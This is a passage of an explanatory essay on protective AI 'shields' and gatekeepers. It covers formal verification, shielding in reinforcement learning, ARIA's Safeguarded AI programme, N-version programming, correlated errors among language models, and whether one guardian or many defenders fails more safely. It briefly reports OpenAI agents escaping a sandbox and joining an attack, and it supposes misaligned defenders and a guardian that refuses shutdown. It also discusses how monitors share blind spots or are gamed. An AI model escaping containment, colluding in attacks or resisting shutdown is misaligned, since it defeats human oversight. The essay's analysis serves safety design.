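A shield that acts once an hour for ten years takes 87,600 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is about 92 per cent. If ε is one in 100,000, it is about 42 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. That helps only if the new check looks for errors in the world model, because rerunning the old proof would not reveal them.

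### Trusting only the simple part

Engineers already protect complex systems with simple ones. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller, and a simple backup takes over if the system gets close to breaking its safety rule. The backup performs worse, but engineers can prove more about it. Switching off a moving car's computer wouldn't make the car safe, so Dalrymple and colleagues would give a self-driving car a backup that follows a shorter list of rules. A monitor would check whether the road still matched the conditions in the world model.

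Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, but some errors are unacceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a related method that attaches a small program to the learner to filter its actions. The paper calls this program a shield, but it restricts a single AI and is not an active shield. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. Either way, it interferes only when an action could lead to a broken rule.

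The filter has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. To enforce a rule against going over, it must keep the car out of every state in which going over has become unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues find those states by treating control as a game against the environment. A state is safe only if the controller can keep following the rule from then on, whatever the environment does. The calculation needs only a rough model of the environment, provided the model includes every dangerous thing the real environment can do. Its difficulty depends on the rule and the rough model, not on how complicated the learner is.

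### A tank with a gatekeeper

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the level must never exceed 10 metres. The water rises by at most 2 metres an hour, and the valve takes half an hour to shut. The gatekeeper reads the level and passes on the AI's commands up to 9 metres. Above that, it closes the valve and keeps it closed until the level has fallen.

The water level is 9 metres when the valve starts to close and can rise by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before the valve is shut, so it never exceeds 10 metres. This proof doesn't depend on the AI's motives, so it holds even if the AI is trying to flood the town.

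A real gauge is less obliging. If *H* is the highest permitted level, *r* the fastest rise, *c* the closing time, *s* the time between readings and *e* the largest error in a reading, the gatekeeper must close the valve at

*H* − *r*(*c* + *s*) − *e*

With a reading every six minutes and an error of up to 10 centimetres, that is 10 − 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 8.7 metres. Greater uncertainty about the equipment leaves the AI less room to act. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) applies the same idea to a tank with upper and lower limits, and its filter can adjust the numbers in a command as well as switch things on and off.

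All of this rests on assumptions that the proof does not establish. If a storm fills the tank at 3 metres an hour, the level reaches 10.5 metres. It may also go too high if the valve sticks, somebody tampers with the gauge, or the AI finds another way to let water in, as OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox in July. The proof also does not show that 10 metres is the right limit, or that the town gets enough water, since an AI that never opened the valve would satisfy the rule.

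The rules that limit a protective AI can conflict with each other. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must not run when there is methane. The original rules assume that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the rules contradict each other, and a fixed filter on the AI's actions has to drop one of them or let the AI act unchecked. The paper proposes a filter that detects the failed assumption and repairs its own rules while running. That may suit a mine, but if a planetary shield could revise its mandate in an emergency, governments that had inspected the old mandate would have much less reason to rely on the shield.

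### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build gatekeepers for much larger systems through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple, who directed it, wanted advanced AI to help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. One possible use was balancing a power grid, where a controller has to match supply to demand continually as the wind drops or people switch on appliances. A grid has far more parts than a tank, but engineers understand its physics and can measure its state.

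Dalrymple also hoped that such systems would eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs. He argued that governments and companies were more likely to cooperate if they believed that this defence was less than 15 years away and that, in the meantime, AI inside gatekeepers could earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would. It could then be rational for them to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees.

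In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary skills. Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, added in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She was concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with computer security. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration had become a formally verified firewall that AI would build to harden the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

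As of late 2026 the programme had £59 million in funding and a year left to run. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it was inviting teams to write security software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team would then try to break. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research on the mathematical languages that world models and certificates would need. A gatekeeper for a working power grid is still a goal of the programme.

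Its best evidence comes from an older American project, DARPA's HACMS programme, which used formally verified software on real vehicles, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. So proofs about software can hold up against an intelligent opponent.

### Writing the rule for a shield

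Now return to the shield that protects rivers and reservoirs, and suppose its owners want it to neutralize only replicators that meet agreed criteria. They could write the rule like this, for every object *x* and every time *t*:

Neutralize(*x*, *t*) → Replicator(*x*) and Listed(*x*)

The arrow means that the shield may neutralize *x* only if *x* is a replicator and is on the list. A small checker could apply this rule instantly. The difficulty is connecting the rule's terms to real objects.

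"Replicator" covers every bacterium in the river, so "Listed" has to separate the threats from the rest. It could mean a close match with a catalogue of known threats, but that would miss anything new, and a loose match might include a harmless relative. The owners could instead define it as anything that would cause widespread harm if left alone, but then the checker would have to predict the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with DNA synthesis. They think engineers could soon build a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A machine that judged any sequence would need a world model of how molecular structure causes disease, which biologists don't have. By Dalrymple's test, a good early use for a gatekeeper is one that scientists already broadly understand and can measure in detail, and an unknown pathogen meets neither condition.

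The checker also faces the oracle problem. It receives only a report about *x*, so it can at most enforce that the shield neutralizes only what the sensors report as a listed replicator. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them, which would stop an attacker from forging reports. But an attacker could still pour a few real replicators into the water beside an intact sensor to make the shield flood a whole reservoir with countermeasure.

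The rule limits what the shield aims at, but a countermeasure released in a river reaches everything in the water. A better specification would limit the effects, for example by requiring that no other species lose more than 1 per cent of its population. Proving that would take a model of the river's ecology. If the model accounted for what ecologists don't know, including how the countermeasure might change over the years, it would probably include a possible disaster after every release, so the checker would never approve one.

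Refusing the AI's command is always safe in the tank, but a shield has no safe default, because doing nothing leaves people exposed to the replicator. If the owners add a rule that the shield must neutralize every listed replicator within 20 hours, they may run into the same problem as the mine, with a release breaking one rule and waiting breaking the other.

Attackers who studied the rule would make all of this worse. They could design a replicator that just misses the criteria, as with the catalogue, or a harmless particle that meets them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept Goodhart's law, that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once somebody optimizes against it. A proof can cover every attack included in the world model, but an attacker will look for one it left out. Keeping the criteria secret would help, but then other countries couldn't inspect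 them.

### The objections and the replies

Dalrymple acknowledged in 2024 that people commonly considered guarantees of this sort impossible or impractical. One common reason is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This is true, but a shield with a sufficiently uncertain model could never act. They also argue that an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must predict the world well, so if AI is dangerous, good models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the model has to include everything that might go wrong, and an AI's predictions may be in a form no person can audit.

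Their best answer is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute a particular number, such as the 2 metres an hour, which is hard to do when the only evidence is a long run of successful tests. Developers tested ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day.

Another objection is that nobody can define harm precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches also need some definition of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by drafting specifications and looking for cases where two drafts disagree. That would find many mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide whether to accept a small risk to a river to reduce a larger risk to a city before the checker could enforce anything.

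The effort that proofs require has looked like the biggest practical obstacle, since specialists must do a great deal of work to verify even simple properties of software. The advocates have had the stronger case on this point, because AI has improved faster than ARIA expected. But even an easily produced proof holds only under its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

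Time may be the more serious difficulty. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple told the *Guardian* in January 2026 that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He said the next best thing was to control the systems and limit the damage.

### Limits that a small checker could enforce

A gatekeeper is a good tool for limiting damage. Instead of proving that each release is justified, the shield's owners could prove that releases stay within fixed bounds. Suppose a permit lasts six hours and the valve can release at most 5 kilograms an hour, so one permit allows at most 30 kilograms. To keep the total within 100 kilograms a month, the gatekeeper refuses a new permit whenever the amount already released, plus whatever outstanding permits could still release, exceeds 70 kilograms. This is the tank example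 again, with a margin for outstanding permits.

The same method works for other limits, though each has its own assumptions.

| Limit | What the checker enforces | What the owners still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | At most 100 kilograms a month | The meter works, and there is no other stock |
| Place | Release only at listed points | Nobody can fake the location, and the current doesn't carry the countermeasure somewhere worse |
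| Type of action | Only countermeasures that people have approved | The tank contains what its label says |
| Expiry | No release after the permit runs out | The clock is right, and the valve shuts if the power fails |

Dalrymple and colleagues think some limits of this kind are within reach for AI hardware too, including chips that provably work only in one place, stop after a set time or shut down on a remote command. These limits could be useful even if the more ambitious guarantees are never achieved.

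Proofs would also help with Drexler's inspection problem, because rivals could examine only the short gatekeeper program that checks the AI's actions, rather than the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which governments have signed partly because each could verify the others' actions. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the gatekeeper in the proof is the one installed on the valve, which Ammann lists among the problems still to solve.

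Each limit restricts the shield's defence as much as its mistakes. If the shield could release at most 100 kilograms and an outbreak needed 500, people would have to raise the cap during the attack, with little time to check whether the outbreak was real. If the cap were 500 from the start, a false alarm could release five times as much. A checker can enforce either cap, but choosing between them depends on how often the shield's judgement is wrong, which no proof can establish.

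## One guardian or many: how each fails

Having several defenders examine the same evidence might make a shield's mistakes rarer, and the others might be able to stop one that goes bad. Goertzel's AI nanny would lack both advantages, but as a single authority it could act at once and would have no rivals to fight.

The table compares the two designs on eight kinds of failure, for the case where the many defenders are about equally strong and tend to fail for different reasons.

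| Failure | One guardian | Many defenders | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed threat | Everyone is exposed | Another defender may catch it | Many |
| False alarm | One source of mistakes | More sources, unless several must agree | Many with a vote, otherwise one |
| Misaligned defender | Nobody can stop it | The others may be able to stop it | Many, unless one can do irreparable harm alone |
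| Seizure by people | They control everything | They control one part | Many, with the same exception |
| Conflict between defenders | None once it is in charge | Possible at any time | One |
| Slow agreement | It needs nobody's agreement | A vote takes time | One |
| Loss of a defender | The whole defence stops | The rest carry on if they have spare capacity | Many |
| Inability to switch off | People may be unable to stop it, and have no replacement | Each owner can stop one part, but may not want to go first | Many |

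### Missed threats and false alarms

Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of threats. If five such monitors make their mistakes independently, all five miss the same threat with probability 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that all five share, such as a kind of pathogen that none of them learned to recognise, all five miss about one threat in 100, a thousand times as many.

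The number of false alarms that lead to a strike depends on who may act. If any of the five defenders may strike alone, the chance of striking a harmless thing rises from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5 per cent. With twenty defenders it would be 18 per cent. Requiring three of the five to agree makes wrongful strikes very rare, but then the shield misses any threat that three of them miss.

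| Rule for striking | Wrongful strikes, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | Wrongful strikes, a tenth of errors shared | Misses, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.001% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single monitor, even when the monitors share some weaknesses. But shared errors make its wrongful strikes a hundred times as common as they would be if the monitors erred independently, which matters a great deal if each strike kills somebody.

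A single guardian could also contain five detectors and require three to agree. The arithmetic therefore supports redundancy, but it supports separate owners only if their detectors would differ from one another more than a single owner's would.

A second person's judgement has helped before. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to the Foresight Institute, a Soviet submarine captain wrongly believed American ships were attacking him and decided to launch nuclear weapons at them, but Vasili Arkhipov vetoed the launch. Arkhipov was on the same submarine and presumably had much the same information, so he prevented the launch by interpreting that information differently.

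### Bridge cables and missile programs

Drexler thought redundancy could make a shield reliable, and his example was a bridge that hangs from several cables. In it, each cable breaks about once a year, one cable can hold the bridge, and crews replace broken cables every day. A bridge with one cable would fall about once a year, but a bridge with five would fall only if all five broke on the same day, which would happen about once in 18 billion (365<sup>4</sup>) years.

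An earthquake or a flaw in the steel could still snap all five cables at once. Spare copies don't protect against a design flaw, so Drexler also wanted design diversity, in which separate teams design different parts to do the same job.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separate teams make different mistakes. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same simple missile defence program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 tests, they ran it on a million more.

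Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of the shared ones. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones behind. If so, the faults that remained in a well-tested shield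 would be especially likely to be shared.

They cautioned that they had tested one small program and had not shown that diversity never works. Their result did mean that engineers who assume independence will expect too much from diversity.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents running models from several companies and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

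Voting still helped. Individual programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. But one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. The groups that failed at all averaged about 415 failures each, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a third that is right. None of the accepted programs by OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so using Codex alone would have worked better than voting, if anyone had known in advance that it was the best programmer.

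### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Defenders with separate owners may still depend on similar AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In another, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

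Models from the same company made more similar errors, as expected. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which is worse for a shield. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also had language models mark each other's answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family above a more accurate rival. A defender that checks another could likewise approve a mistake because it would have made the same one.

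Deciding whether something is a threat is often a matter of probability, like a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters are equally good and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

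*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15 per cent of the error variance, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 removes 53 per cent. Averaging more such models could never remove more than 23 per cent.

Voting can do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so on 14.1 per cent of questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. This is a good reason for a shield to let a single dissenting defender start a closer investigation, even if it can't start a strike.

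None of these tests involved real threats, and some of the models are now old. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys, since two models that both answer correctly would then be marked wrong together. These results don't establish what share of misses five defenders would have in common, but they suggest that one-tenth is optimistic.

### A bad update and a shared model

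Many copies of a protective system can fail together without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of the Windows machines that the company's software was meant to protect. Each machine had its own copy of the software, but the copies offered no redundancy because they all received the same fault. A company that used CrowdStrike on both its main computers and its backups could have lost both. The fault spread automatically, much faster than people could repair the machines by hand.

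Many defenders could fail together in the same way if they all used one company's AI model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, analyses this risk for organisations whose AI agents share a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on. A bank can normally survive one borrower's failure because the others keep paying. But a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, so adding more agents can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

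The same limit applies to detection, where Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors with the same blind spot gives no protection against anything inside it. Monitors built on one model would be especially likely to share a blind spot. A shared model also attracts attackers, because they gain more from breaking it as more organisations use it, while it may become no harder to break.

Their argument about prevention is more pessimistic about shields. Removing a dangerous ability from an AI system works against every later attacker, whereas a detector has to improve as fast as attackers do. Against irreversible harm, they argue, monitoring does nothing and only prevention helps. If catastrophes arrive at random at a rate *λ* per year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

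1 − e<sup>−*λT*</sup>

At 1 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5 per cent, however good the monitors are. Halving the annual rate through prevention cuts the ten-year chance to 4.9 per cent.

That conclusion comes largely from the model's assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, that the irreversible catastrophe happens too suddenly for anyone to react. They represent an agent's riskiness with two or three numbers that drift at random around a normal level. A hidden change can push the numbers in a dangerous direction, and monitors take partial, noisy readings at intervals. The catastrophe is a separate event. The assumption fits an agent that sends a payment it can't recall much better than it fits a replicator, whose growth gives a shield some warning. The parameters are also illustrative and aren't calibrated to real systems. And owners can remove abilities only from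 systems they control, so a shield would still need to detect what outsiders build.

### When one bad defender is enough

Having several defenders makes it less likely that all go bad, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose each defender has a 5 per cent chance in a decade of becoming misaligned or falling into the hands of people who want to abuse it. With one guardian, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent. With five independent defenders, the chance that at least three go bad is about 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent.

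The many-defender design is much safer if the other four can stop a rogue member, and much more dangerous if the rogue is too strong for them or can do its damage in a single act. The design would be safest if no single defender held the means to cause a catastrophe, even though the shield as a whole did.

The Foresight Institute uses Google as an example of how central systems attract capture. Google's employees gathered personal data in one place. A foreign state hacked the company, and the US government used national security letters to demand customers' information. Five defenders that store their data on one company's servers would have the same weakness.

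Defenders that talk to each other can also turn harmful together. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their behavior becomes correlated even when they run on different models. A compromised member can then persuade the others as well as attack them. Something similar happened in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack after reading about it on a message board.

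### Delay, conflict and the off switch

Suppose five defenders need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to judge a threat that doubles every hour. If any one of them may act alone, the threat has doubled by the time the shield responds. If three must agree, it has grown 16-fold, and if all five must agree, about 65,000-fold. A single guardian would not have to wait for other defenders, but it would also lose their second opinions.

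Faulty members make agreement harder still. Nagaraj and Lee cite the classic result that a group exchanging ordinary messages can reliably agree only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. The group therefore needs at least four members to cope with one faulty member and seven to cope with two. If every member can sign its messages and reach all the others directly, three and five members are enough.

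Some systems avoid delay by switching to a safe state when their parts disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two programs made each decision, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A shield has no safe default, but it could require different numbers of votes for different actions. Any one defender could close the gates between two reservoirs, while releasing a countermeasure would need three votes.

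The best argument for a single guardian is that several armed defenders could attack one another. This could happen by mistake, as when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery in 2003, or because one defender fears that another is getting too strong. A single guardian removes this danger only after it has taken control, and the race to build one could start a war.

Many defenders cope better with outages than a single guardian if they have spare capacity. Suppose each is out of action 1 per cent of the time and the shield needs four of its five. If the outages are independent, the shield falls short about 0.1 per cent of the time, a tenth as often as a single guardian. But losing members makes the rest harder to police. If attackers need three times their target's strength, no defender can safely hold more than a quarter of the total. Five equal defenders hold a fifth each. When one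 drops out, the rest hold a quarter each, which is the limit. When a second drops out, each holds a third, and the other two together are too weak to police it.

This also makes it hard for the owners to switch the shield off. An owner who thought the whole project had become dangerous could stop only one part of it, which would weaken that owner and leave the others harder to control. The owners could agree to stop together, but each would have to trust the others to comply. That is still better than a single guardian that refuses to stop. Even an obedient one would leave people undefended while engineers repaired it, whereas engineers could repair five defenders one at a time.

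### What independence would take

Having many defenders looks better overall than having a single guardian if one failed defender can't cause a catastrophe by itself and the defenders fail in different ways. If either condition doesn't hold, having many defenders loses much of its advantage, though a single guardian isn't necessarily safer.

Separate ownership won't make defenders independent. Hardware engineers, according to Knight and Leveson, don't rely on chance to produce diversity. They look for ways in which supposedly separate parts could fail together and then change the design. For a shield, that would mean at least the following:

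- **Different evidence.** Two AI models that read the same faulty sensor will both be wrong. One defender could look for a pathogen's genetic material while another checks whether a sample infects cells.
- **Different methods.** Some defenders should use models with separate training data, and some should rely on laboratory tests or human experts. The most accurate models tend to err alike, so the owners may have to accept a slightly weaker one that makes different mistakes.
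- **Separate updates.** If only one defender in five installs an update at a time, a fault like CrowdStrike's can disable only that one before the others notice.
- **Separate suppliers and passwords.** Otherwise someone who breaks into one company or steals one administrator's account controls several defenders.
- **Votes in secret.** Each defender should record its judgement before it sees anyone else's.

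The rules are the hardest thing to diversify, because all the defenders have to agree on what counts as a threat. Some of the AI-written missile programs went wrong where the specification was ambiguous. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three. It would be better to have two groups write the rules separately and then examine every case where the versions conflict.

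The owners could measure how independently the defenders fail by releasing harmless imitations of threats and counting how often the defenders miss the same one. About 300 imitations without a joint miss would give 95 per cent confidence that the joint miss rate is below one in 100. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. People whose ideas about threats differ from the defenders' would have to design the imitations, because testers who shared the defenders' blind spots would leave out the threats the defenders miss.
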